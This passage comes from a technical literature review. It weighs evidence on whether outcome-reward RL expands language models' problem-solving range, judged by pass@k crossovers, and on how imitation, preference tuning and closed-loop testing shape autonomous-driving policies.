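These runs had no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so such a penalty cannot explain the losses. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, first-attempt accuracy was similar and coverage at 128 attempts was much lower. They suggest that the model stays near its starting point because it learns only from answers it generates itself, and almost anything unusual it writes is wrong. A model that instead learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. This supports Li and Liu's argument that imitation can extend a model's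 range.

### Why the base model overtakes

The formula for the best policy under a penalty does not predict a crossover. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every problem. At β = 0.1, a 1% chance of success becomes 99.6%. No problem gets harder, so the trained model should be ahead at any number of attempts. When problems do get harder, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as the limited number of answers the model samples or the way training on one problem changes the model's answers to others.

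*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) questions how common crossovers are. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k come from the same answers, so two curves can cross by chance even when each point has a small error bar. Yang required good statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at some number of attempts and behind at a larger one. Only one of nine public models, tested with the usual limits on answer length, met this standard, and only narrowly. Yue and colleagues had analysed four of the nine. The curves for all four visibly crossed, but three of the crossings could have been due to chance.

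The length limit can also change the result. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off in 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR, a model trained from it. The two models' curves did not cross at that limit, but they did at 32,000 tokens, where the base model was cut off in only 6% of its answers.

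Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, with the limit at 32,000 tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Lead over base model at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 5.3 points | 0.8 points |
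| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 3.7 points | −0.1 points |

The two smaller models' crossovers met Yang's standard, but neither of the larger models showed a reliable loss. ProRL's developers had argued that earlier crossovers reflected too little training, but ProRL's own crossover suggests that longer training does not always prevent one. The models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison does not establish why the larger ones had no reliable loss.

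Averages also hide opposite effects on individual problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one 105 times and the other not at all. In general, outcome rewards made hard problems easier, and the losses when many attempts were allowed came from the 2–3% of problems solved by the base model that the trained model could no longer solve. The trained model kept giving the same wrong answer on these problems, and it still failed most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution from the base model. Training can therefore remove a behaviour that the base model could produce in a practical number of attempts, which the simple picture of elicitation leaves out.

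Yang also trained several models from one base model and gave each up to 4,096 attempts at 3,000 new problems. All four models trained on outcome rewards fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

### Whether outcome rewards extend what a model can do

A fall in total coverage does not rule out new abilities, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable.

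They attribute the losses to the problems that training concentrates on. During training, the model usually makes eight attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is already almost certain to solve it in 256, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but can make the model's answers less varied. Continuing from the fifth pass through the training data to the twentieth raised average first-attempt accuracy on two difficult benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered average pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

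Chen and colleagues therefore tried training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's. They conclude that outcome rewards can extend a model's reasoning. But a model that fails 256 times may still be able to solve the problem. With a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, it would fail that many times in a row about 60% of the time. Also, when all eight attempts fail, training can only make those wrong answers less likely. It provides no correct answer to learn from, so the solutions that appear later probably come from information the model already had.

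Two later results give weaker support than they seem to for the view that outcome rewards only make a model more reliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, because a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 2.1 points on the first attempt while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a 30-problem test, that fall would correspond to solving 19 problems instead of 20. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a small OLMo model through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, so the share of problems it never solved fell from 5.5% to 3.1%. They argue that the knowledge was there from the start, since coverage was already high. But the fall in unsolved problems is hard to explain if training only made the model more reliable, unless the extra solutions were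 lucky guesses.

Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. Bangera and Gupta trained probes to detect mistakes they had planted in the reasoning, and the probes worked about equally well at every stage of training. Another probe could tell early stages from late ones at the final answer but hardly at all during the reasoning. But first-attempt accuracy had risen by only 3.3 points, so there may have been little new reasoning to find. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. The study concludes that outcome rewards built these features from scratch, though the base model may instead have had them and used them for something else.

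By late 2026, researchers broadly agreed that outcome rewards make a model much more reliable on problems it can sometimes solve. They still disagreed about whether the training also lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before. Base models do not always overtake trained ones, since the result depends on the model, the length limit and the number of attempts. Evidence that training creates entirely new abilities is limited, because a finite number of failures cannot show that the base model lacked them. Most of these experiments used mathematics problems and open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the longest training runs at large AI companies.

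### From solved problems to predicted consequences

Even if outcome rewards created new mathematical abilities, this would not show that they create transition models. A model that solves a problem in one response acts only on its own text, so it can get better at choosing a method without learning how anything else responds. A change in the model's chance of answering correctly is evidence about a transition model only if the task cannot be done well without one.

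Programming comes closer to requiring a world model, because to write a correct program without running it, a model usually needs some information about what each line will do. But it can also pass the tests by adapting a familiar solution, and pass@k does not distinguish between these two ways of succeeding. A better test would be to have the model predict the output of unfamiliar programs before and after training, including programs with mistakes it would not make itself.

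Yue and colleagues recommend training models over several rounds of interaction with an environment, to give them experience that pretraining did not. For a coding agent, an error message is information about what an edit did. However, ordinary reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of what the agent wrote and does not train it to predict the message. Like a myopic agent, it may learn only which edits tend to work.

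A more direct experiment would train four copies of one model, one each on expert demonstrations, outcome rewards, human preferences between complete attempts, and predicting what the environment does after each action. Researchers could then ask every copy to predict the results of actions it would normally avoid, and test whether it still performed well when the environment changed. If the copy trained on preferences predicted these results much better than the starting model did, even after the starting model had received a little training in how to report its predictions, that would be good evidence that preference training had added information about how the environment responds to actions. If the copy only chose better actions, it might have learned to use information it already had, or just to rank the actions it was likely to need.

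## Driving learned by imitation

When a car drifts towards the kerb, it has to drive on from there, and other road users react to where it goes. An imitating policy's errors therefore accumulate in driving, as theory predicts. Driving well among other people also seems to require predicting how they will respond. Recordings are plentiful because every car fitted with sensors captures the behaviour of its driver and of the vehicles around it. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at the self-driving company Waymo estimated in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* that a model learned as much about driving the company's car from ten miles of watching other road users as from two or three miles of demonstrations.

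Researchers test driving policies in two ways. In open-loop evaluation, they give the policy a recorded moment and measure how far its predicted path is from the human driver's. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. Two large industry studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about whether more imitation keeps improving closed-loop driving.

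### A plateau at one kilometre

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a simple network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of human driving, doubling the amount each time. In the main experiments, the network received a single image from a front camera, the car's speed, acceleration and jerk (how fast the acceleration is changing), and an instruction for any upcoming turn or lane change. It predicted the car's path over the next three seconds. The researchers left out earlier images because the recent past predicts the near future so well that a network can ignore the road.

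The open-loop error, measured as the average distance between the predicted and true end points, kept falling. It went from 0.936 metres with 4,096 hours of data to 0.912 metres with 8,192 hours, an improvement of 2.6%. By extending a curve fitted to their results, the researchers estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000.

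The cost rises so steeply because the curve has a floor. With the largest error set to 1, the error after *x* hours is

E(*x*) = 0.543 + 1.358 × *x*^(−0.396).

At 8,192 hours the second term is 0.038 and the total is 0.581, so even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7%. This floor applies to one network. A version with a larger image encoder reached the same error with about 3,000 hours.

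The closed-loop results levelled off much sooner. The researchers tested the networks in two simulated motorway scenarios with very little traffic and measured the average distance the car drove before leaving the road. The distance increased up to 256 hours of data and then stayed at about 1 km, although the largest dataset was 32 times bigger. At 100 km/h, a car covers 1 km in 36 seconds. Varying the training images to bring them closer to the simulator's images made no difference, and neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path.

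This test requires hardly any information about other drivers. To stay in its lane on an almost empty motorway, a car has to detect drift and steer back, which a simple rule can do. The plateau is therefore poor evidence that imitation cannot teach a policy how traffic responds, because that information would have helped little on this test. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift.

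### Waymo's opposite result

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, on a dataset of 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The models received the positions, headings and speeds of tracked road users over the previous five seconds, a map of the road and the state of the traffic lights, all as processed data rather than camera images. They predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once.

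For the closed-loop test, the researchers briefly trained each model to plan for the Waymo car alone along a given route. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible plans. A program picked the plan closest on average to the others, with an adjustment for how far each one advanced, and carried out its first tenth of a second. Some surrounding road users replayed their recorded movements, while others were simulated and could react. The car failed a scenario if it caused a collision or advanced much more or much less than the human driver had.

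| | NVIDIA | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 16 to 8,192 hours | 447,000 hours in the full dataset |
| Model size | 18 or 32 million parameters | 0.9 to 118 million parameters |
| Input | Usually one camera image, with the car's current motion | Five seconds of tracked road users, a map and traffic lights |
| Output | One path for the car | Many possible movements for up to eight road users |
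| Closed-loop test | Lane-keeping on a nearly empty motorway | Varied 30-second scenarios |
| Result | No improvement after 256 hours | Failures kept falling with more computation |

The number of failures fell roughly as a power law with a floor as the researchers used more computation to train larger models on more data. They caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a power law. Two of their three kinds of failure measure departure from the human driver's progress rather than danger, so the count favours a model trained to copy people.

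The forms of output may explain some of the difference between the studies. If half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to predict one path with the smallest average error may steer between them, into the obstacle. A generative model can assign a probability to each route and follow one of them. But this matters less on an empty motorway, and the two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to identify the cause.

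Waymo's original training task also comes close to learning a transition model. At each step, the model predicts every road user's next movement, sometimes including the Waymo car's, from what all of them have done so far. It could learn that vans often brake when a car edges over. But the recordings show what happened after people chose an action, which is not always what the action would cause. Drivers tend to edge over when a van already looks ready to yield. If vans braked after 80% of the recorded attempts, a car that edged over without checking whether the van looked ready to yield would succeed less often.

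Good performance in Waymo's test also does not show that the car plans, because the program picks the most typical of the 128 plans without working out how other drivers would respond to each.

Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch because they compared models that differed in design, size and training objective. Those differences cannot explain every mismatch. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) describes models that had the same design and data and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their open-loop losses were almost identical, but their closed-loop driving differed substantially.

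The choice of open-loop measure matters too. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes that a plain distance error does not reliably predict closed-loop performance. The NAVSIM benchmark's composite score, which includes safety and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores across eight methods, but still put some of them in the wrong order.

Later papers do not always describe this evidence accurately. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) credits Naumann and colleagues with steady closed-loop gains as data increased, but they reported no gains beyond 256 hours of data. Naumann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues for an early closed-loop plateau, while Baniodeh and colleagues cite the same study for a power law.

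### Copying the wrong cause

A policy can match recordings closely by relying on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light is already on in most frames that show braking. A network can therefore predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian who made the driver brake. When this network drives, it does not start braking, because the light it relies on comes on only after the car brakes.

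Hiding the light does not solve the problem, because the car's own motion gives similar information. A car that is slowing down now will probably still be slowing a tenth of a second later, whatever the reason. More recordings may not help either, since the same shortcut works in nearly all of them. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that the developers of ChauffeurNet, an earlier imitation-trained system, randomly hid the car's past motion during training to discourage this shortcut. Naumann and colleagues removed earlier images but kept the car's acceleration and jerk, which can still reveal that the driver has begun to brake. The shortcut could make a car brake late, but it less obviously explains why a car would leave an empty motorway.

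Newer systems still have the problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls it an open challenge and notes that models can drive competitively using only the car's own motion and navigation instructions. Design changes can reduce the problem. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) presents a network that makes a planning decision from the surroundings alone before combining it with information about the car's motion. This network relied less on the shortcut and coped better with complex scenes.

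Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found a different kind of false cue. They trained behaviour-cloning policies on up to 80,000 nine-second scenes, about 200 hours, and then removed other vehicles from the simulator. The car left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, even though it had no other vehicles to hit or wait for. This drop in performance was smaller for policies trained on more data. The researchers conclude that the policies relied partly on the mere presence of other vehicles. Empty roads may also have been unfamiliar, since most of the training scenes contained several vehicles.

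The researchers also used linear probes to test whether the policy's activations contained predictions of where other vehicles would go. The probes were more accurate on the activations than on the raw input, so the policy had learned something about other vehicles' movements. This advantage stopped growing at about 10,000 scenes, while closed-loop driving improved until about 20,000. In episodes that ended in a collision, the signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash.

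To test whether these predictions affected the policy's plan, the researchers altered the activations so that another vehicle appeared to be heading somewhere else. The policy's own planned path, read by another probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases. Imitation had therefore produced predictions that could influence the plan, although the researchers measured the change inside the network and not in the car's driving. The predictions also fall short of a transition model, because they give a single path for the other vehicle regardless of what the car does.

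### Other explanations for a plateau

A policy that stops improving may lack a world model, but covariate shift, missing history and unrealistic images can produce the same result.

Covariate shift limits the benefit of more recordings of careful drivers, and more open-loop training can make driving worse. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the driving model AutoVLA hit pedestrians more often in closed-loop tests after further open-loop training for scenarios missing from its original recordings. Its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 36% to 75%. After two rounds of closed-loop training, AutoVLA and two other models were better at completing these scenarios than their open-loop versions.

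Poor recovery under covariate shift is better evidence that a driving policy does not plan than that it lacks the information for planning. In a car that plans, failure to recover would be a sign of a missing world model, since the car could work out how to recover if it could predict the results of its steering. But a policy that goes straight from observation to action may contain the same information and still fail, if nothing in its training connected that information to the right action in an unfamiliar position.

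Imitation is harder without history when an expert's action depends on something the current observation doesn't show. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) compares policies that choose each action from the current state with policies that commit to 25 actions at a time. The single-action policies almost completely failed on the control tasks tested, even with a continuous stream of new demonstrations that ruled out a shortage of data. Compounding errors may not fully explain this, because a policy acting on randomly delayed observations did well. The gap between the two kinds of policy narrowed when the researchers changed the demonstrations so that each action depended only on the current state. NVIDIA's network, which saw one image at a time, could have had the same difficulty.

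The gap between real and simulated images could also have affected NVIDIA's result, since varying the training images may not have closed it. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) avoided this gap by training and testing a policy in the same simulator. After learning from only 3.3 hours of driving, the policy reportedly drove for hours without a collision, with no other traffic on the road. This suggests that 1 km is not a general limit on how far a policy trained by imitation can drive. The evidence is weak, because Kieto observed the drives without measuring them systematically, and the policy received the exact position of the lane ahead.

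Images cannot fully explain the plateaus, however. Jeon and colleagues' behaviour-cloning policy worked from the positions of vehicles and roads instead of images, and it still levelled off after about 50 hours of data. A policy trained on rewards in the same simulator crashed much less often, so the scenes themselves did not set the limit. Another possible cause is the shortage of critical but rare events in the data, which *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists among imitation's main limits, along with covariate shift and dependence on expert data. Rare events could matter a great deal in busy traffic, but hardly at all in NVIDIA's lane-keeping test.

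### Turns that fail by a few degrees

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating these causes, though it studied turns at junctions, which are simpler than merging. It tested six leading driving models on 269 turns from three simulators built from real recordings. On NAVSIM, where the car never has to continue from its own mistakes, the four models with a score planned 86–95% of turns successfully. In closed-loop driving, where it does, the six models completed only 36% of turns on average, even though the standard was more lenient. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles in which the car was at fault. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

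The researchers ruled out several explanations, including late instructions and flaws in the simulated images. They then rotated the car by 4° as it entered junctions that a model normally handled. When they rotated it in the direction that caused each model the most trouble, the car failed 22 of 88 turns across three models. Shifting it sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. They also corrected the models' plans during failed turns, usually by less than 2° at a time. The car then completed 36 of 71 turns, compared with three when corrections of the same size were in a random direction. The models could plan a turn from positions a human driver had reached, but they corrected their own small errors too weakly.

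Gao and colleagues then trained a lane-keeping model that was not designed for turns at junctions. They left its vision encoder unchanged and adjusted only 5% of its parameters. Training on ordinary recordings raised its success rate in one simulator from 19% to 51%. DAgger, which adds labelled data from the model's own driving, then raised the rate to 76%, and the model also improved in the two simulators where it had not trained. Without that data, its success rate on turns was 9 to 15 percentage points lower, depending on the simulator.

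These labels gave the model a path back to the human driver's line without requiring it to predict where an error would lead or how anyone would react. Part of the original failure therefore came from the limited range of situations in the training data, and imitation could repair that part once the data included the model's own mistakes. Covering errors was not enough by itself, though. When the researchers deliberately pushed the car off course and trained the model on the way back, it recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without them, but it did not complete more of the turns it drove without a push.

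### How to separate the causes

To find out whether a policy trained by imitation stops improving because it lacks information about other drivers, researchers would need a test in which those drivers react, such as merging in dense traffic. Turning at a junction is less suitable because it depends mainly on the road and the car. Researchers could take a policy that had stopped improving and train separate copies, each with one addition: images from the simulator used for testing, several seconds of history, or expert labels for situations the policy had driven into. Another copy would learn to predict how other drivers respond to different actions, including actions an expert would avoid, with no new labels for how to drive. A control copy would train for longer with no other change. This control matters because Gao and colleagues first attributed a gain to changing the navigation route,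 but extra training without new data accounted for most of it.

If better images, history or labels improved lane-keeping but not merging, and practice at predicting other drivers did improve merging, the most likely cause of the plateau would be a lack of transition information. If the car could learn from expert labels alone to merge among drivers whose reactions it had not met in training, the original plateau would not be evidence that imitation cannot supply the information merging requires. Probes could then test whether the improved policy predicted that other drivers would respond differently if the car edged over than if it held back, or had only learned which action to take.

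## Driving policies tuned on preferences

Imitation learning usually penalises a path by its distance from the one a human driver took, whatever the direction. In an emergency stop, a car that halts a metre beyond the human's position may hit the vehicle in front, while one that halts a metre short does no harm, yet both get the same penalty. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an example like this to argue for training on comparisons, which can mark the shorter stop as better. Several groups have fine-tuned imitation-trained driving policies this way. A program or another model usually ranks the paths, because people take a long time to do it.

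### Choosing among twelve paths

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues at Waymo and Carnegie Mellon University (2026) used a language model as the judge in *VL-DPO*. They started from a network pretrained by imitation to predict the movements of eight road users, including the car. They then fine-tuned it on 2,037 recorded scenes to plan for the car alone. In each scene, the network received four seconds of past movement, a map and the state of the traffic lights, and proposed 12 paths for the next five seconds.

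The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts images as well as text and had no special training for this task. It received recent camera images, a top-down drawing of each path, and the car's speed and route instruction. Before picking a path, it was prompted to describe the scene, identify the important objects, predict what the moving ones would do, list the risks and recommend a manoeuvre. Pairing the chosen path with each of the others gave 11 comparisons per scene.

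For each comparison, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] ),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the pretrained model, w the chosen path and l the other one. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss falls as the chosen path gains on the other.

Xu and colleagues tested the results on 479 further scenes. For each scene, human raters had scored three paths from 0 to 10. The model's path is matched to one of these three, and its rater feedback score is that path's score, provided the two are close enough. Displacement error is the average distance between the model's path and the path the raters liked best.

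| Fine-tuning | Rater feedback score | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| DPO on Gemini's choices | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and DPO on human rankings | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and DPO on Gemini's choices | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The paper's main claim is that the final version raised the rater score by 11.94% and reduced displacement error by 10.01% compared with the pretrained model. Imitation alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the rise in score, and adding DPO raised the score by a further 4.07%. The 10.01% reduction depends on a baseline error of 3.195 metres, which the paper gives elsewhere. The table lists 3.11 metres, which would make the reduction 7.6%.

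DPO without imitation raised the rater score by only 2% and made the displacement error much worse. But the imitation in this experiment also used human preferences, because the network copied the path that raters had selected. The table therefore compares two ways of using preferences more than it compares preference-based training with plain imitation.

Tuning on Gemini's choices also led to a higher score than tuning on the human rankings. Xu and colleagues suggest that Gemini's choices contained more information about what to avoid. But the human rankings gave at most three comparisons per scene and covered different paths, so the result does not show that Gemini judges driving better than people do.

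### Comparisons built from rules

Shang and colleagues used a formula instead of a judge. Their policy chooses from a fixed set of 8,192 paths, which they made by grouping similar human drives. They first trained it to favour paths that were both close to the human driver's and safe according to the NAVSIM simulator. NAVSIM takes a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, then multiplies it by measures of whether the car avoids causing a crash and stays on the road. A path that fails either of these tests therefore scores close to zero.

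In each round of the preference stage, the current policy generates 1,024 sample paths. The preferred example is the path with the best combination of safety and closeness to the human path. The rejected example is the path closest to the human's among those with a safety score below 0.3, so it looks human but is dangerous. DPO then adjusts the policy, with additional terms that limit how far it drifts.

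Preference tuning raised the NAVSIM score from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100. Pairing the best sample with the worst raised it only to 89.3, probably because such pairs are too easy to tell apart. A version trained in the first stage only on closeness to human paths scored 82.5, so including the safety rules added 6.3 points before preference tuning began. The comparisons reused the same two measures, so they added no new information about traffic.

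Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not use preference pairs in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. Their system, EMPlan, starts from 256 standard paths and adjusts each to fit the scene. The pretrained model generates the candidates, and a program keeps the quarter closest to the human driver's path. The program then labels each of these as desirable, undesirable or in between, using a combined score for safety, progress, comfort and resemblance to the human's driving.

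The loss, called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, raises the probability of desirable paths and lowers that of undesirable ones relative to the in-between group. Training can therefore use all six paths from a scene with five good ones and one bad one, without anyone choosing which to compare. EMPlan's NAVSIM score rose from 88.3 to 89.6. However, both tuned versions in the comparison also trained directly on numerical scores. Changing the form of those scores accounted for 0.6 of the 1.3 points, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed.

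### Learning an aggressive style

Preferences can also concern driving style. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) aims to make a car drive more aggressively, for example by overtaking a cyclist instead of following. Its system, TrajHF, uses a diffusion model that refines random noise into a path over ten steps.

To find suitable examples, the researchers looked at moments when human drivers had taken over from the car. Some takeovers suggested that the car was too timid or too bold, which helped identify the kinds of scene where driving style matters. The resulting dataset contains 4,489 clips of aggressive driving. During fine-tuning, the policy generates eight paths for a scene, and each path gets a higher reward the closer it is to the recorded aggressive path. Reinforcement learning makes the paths with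 above-average rewards more likely, while a second loss helps preserve the policy's earlier behaviour.

Despite the title, this procedure does not fit a reward model to human comparisons. People's judgements enter through the choice of recordings, and again in the evaluation, where five professional annotators compared paths from the tuned and untuned models in 199 scenes. The researchers had picked scenes in which the untuned model clearly drove in the wrong style. They also tested supervised fine-tuning on the same aggressive recordings:

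| Fine-tuning | Average error of sampled paths | Error of the closest sample | Diversity of samples | Judged at least as good as untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.36 | – |
| Supervised | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 75% |

Supervised training improved both the average path and the closest sample. Reinforcement learning produced the most convincing style and the best average path, but its closest sample was further from the aggressive driver's path than before. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on outcome rewards in mathematics.

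Li and colleagues avoided this drop in variety by giving a hundred times more weight to the loss term that preserves earlier behaviour. The average error was then 1.18 and the closest sample's error 0.75, both lower than before tuning, and the samples stayed as varied as the untuned model's.

TrajHF is better known for its NAVSIM score of 93.95, close to the human drivers' 94.8. The score is little evidence of the effect of preference tuning. Li and colleagues attribute it to the design of the path generator and to selecting the best of 100 samples, and they do not compare tuned and untuned versions on NAVSIM.

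### Tuning a model of the traffic

In the Waymo study *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, Tian and Goel (2025) tuned a small network of one million parameters. It generates the next eight seconds of movement for everyone in a scene, up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Such a model has to contain some information about how road users respond to each other, so improving it could in principle mean improving a transition model.

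The pretrained network generated 64 continuations of each training scene. A program ranked them by how closely they matched what had happened, using collisions, distance from the edge of the road, clearance from other road users, control effort and speed. Tian and Goel paired the 16 closest continuations with the 16 furthest and trained the network on the pairs with a loss similar to DPO's.

The model's realism score, which measures how probable its simulations make the real outcome, rose from 0.721 to 0.739. Nearly all of this gain came from keeping to the map, where the score rose from 0.815 to 0.867, while the score for interactions between road users rose only from 0.778 to 0.786. The tuning therefore improved how well the model stays on the road much more than how well it simulates people's reactions, even though the rankings took clearance and collisions into account.

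The number of comparisons also affected realism. With one comparison for every two scenes, tuning made the simulations less realistic than the original model's. With more comparisons, tuning made them more realistic, but realism eventually fell again when the tuned model moved too far from the original. Tian and Goel interpret this as over-optimisation, in which a model exploits gaps in an incomplete signal.

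### Whether tuning only re-ranks

In nearly all of these studies, the policy proposes paths, a judge ranks them, and training makes the higher-ranked ones more likely. Preference tuning therefore seems to re-rank paths the policy could already propose. In their survey of the field, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that re-ranking cannot recover a path that was never sampled.

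The limit is less strict than it sounds, because the policy can generalise from one scene to another. VL-DPO used about 24,000 candidate paths across 2,037 scenes. If the pretrained model attempts a manoeuvre once in a hundred samples, that manoeuvre should appear in more than 200 of the scenes, and training could make it common in other scenes. A one-in-a-million manoeuvre would have only about a 2% chance of appearing at all, even though the optimal policy for the preference objective with a weak penalty could choose it almost every time.

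VL-DPO's figures are hard to explain as pure re-ranking. Before DPO, the paths Gemini picked were on average 2.95 metres from the raters' favourite, compared with 3.19 metres for the network's most probable paths. If DPO had only moved probability onto paths like Gemini's picks, the error should have fallen, but it rose to 3.79 metres.

The form of the loss may explain this. Suppose the chosen path's probability falls from 10% to 5% and another path's falls from 10% to 0.5%. The loss still improves, because the chosen path is now ten times as likely as the other, but 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to other paths, possibly including some that were not among the twelve candidates. DPO can therefore produce paths that nobody has judged, and nothing ensures that they are good. Adding imitation specifies where the probability should go, which may be why the combination worked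 so much better.

Using candidates from outside the policy has had mixed results. Xu and colleagues got the lowest displacement error in their ablation by combining imitation with DPO on the raters' three paths. Tian and Goel used real recordings as preferred examples and the model's own samples as rejected ones, but realism stayed at 0.720. The model already assigned the recordings a much higher likelihood than its samples, and training increased that difference without teaching it to distinguish its better samples from its worse ones.

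Drawing new samples as the policy changes could let a judge score behaviour that the original policy didn't produce. DriveDPO does this, but it always samples from the same 8,192 paths, so the policy can't learn a path outside that set. TrajHF also samples repeatedly, and it can generate any path. After tuning, its policy overtook cyclists in scenes where the original policy had tended to stay behind them. But its samples also became less varied, and the reward pulled them towards a recorded human manoeuvre. If overtaking was new to the policy in those scenes, the policy is as likely to have learned it from the recording as from exploration.

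### Living with the consequences

Most of these results come from open-loop or nearly open-loop tests. The rater feedback score compares a five-second path with paths that people have already rated. On NAVSIM, the policy plans once, and the simulator carries out the plan for four seconds while other road users move as they did in the recording. Li and colleagues describe NAVSIM's measures as closed-loop, but Yang and colleagues consider the original benchmark, which these studies used, closer to an open-loop test. Chen and colleagues leave tests with reactive traffic to future work.

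This affects training as well as evaluation, because DriveDPO and EMPlan take their preferences from the same simulator. If the merging car edges in front of the van, the simulated van keeps to its recorded speed. The simulator may then mark the merge as a crash, even if a real driver would have braked. A policy trained on many such comparisons could become too cautious in dense traffic, and the comparisons would not teach it how drivers yield.

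VL-DPO's judge is more useful here because Gemini predicts what other road users will do before it chooses a path. But it makes that prediction before comparing the paths, so the procedure doesn't require it to predict how the van would respond to each one. The policy learns only which path Gemini picked. The comparisons used to train the Enduro car were more informative because people judged clips showing what happened after its actions.

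A few preference-tuned policies have driven in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator with traffic that reacts to the car. DriveDPO completed 30.62% of routes without breaking a traffic rule or running out of time. TCP, an older imitation-based system in the same comparison, completed 30.00%, about one route fewer. Shang and colleagues give no Bench2Drive result for their policy without DPO, so the effect of DPO in reactive traffic is unknown. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists a much higher success rate, 71.56%, for Drive My Way, a policy tuned to individual drivers' habits. Drive My Way builds on a pretrained vision-language model, so we cannot tell from its score alone how much the tuning helped.

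*TakeAD* (2025) provides the clearest closed-loop improvement. An expert takes over when the policy gets into trouble. The policy first learns to imitate the expert's corrections, following the DAgger method, and then trains on preferences built from the same takeovers. The cycle ran five times, each time with the latest policy driving, and collected about 33,000 samples. Yang and colleagues report that the share of Bench2Drive routes completed rose from 25.35% to 40.83%, and that the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, rose from 61.82 to 71.39.

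In TakeAD, the candidates can go beyond what the starting policy would propose. Each round puts the car in situations created by the latest version of the policy, and the expert may respond with a manoeuvre the policy has never produced. This could create new driving behaviour. But the corrections alone might account for much of the gain, since DAgger improved turning at junctions without using preferences. The corrections also need not teach the policy to predict what other drivers will do.

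## Driving trained by reward and by explicit world models

A driving policy that practises in a simulator encounters the results of its own actions, whether it learns from an expert's corrections, from preferences or from rewards based on outcomes. Researchers have used rewards on a much larger scale than preferences, so reward training provides more evidence about what practice adds.
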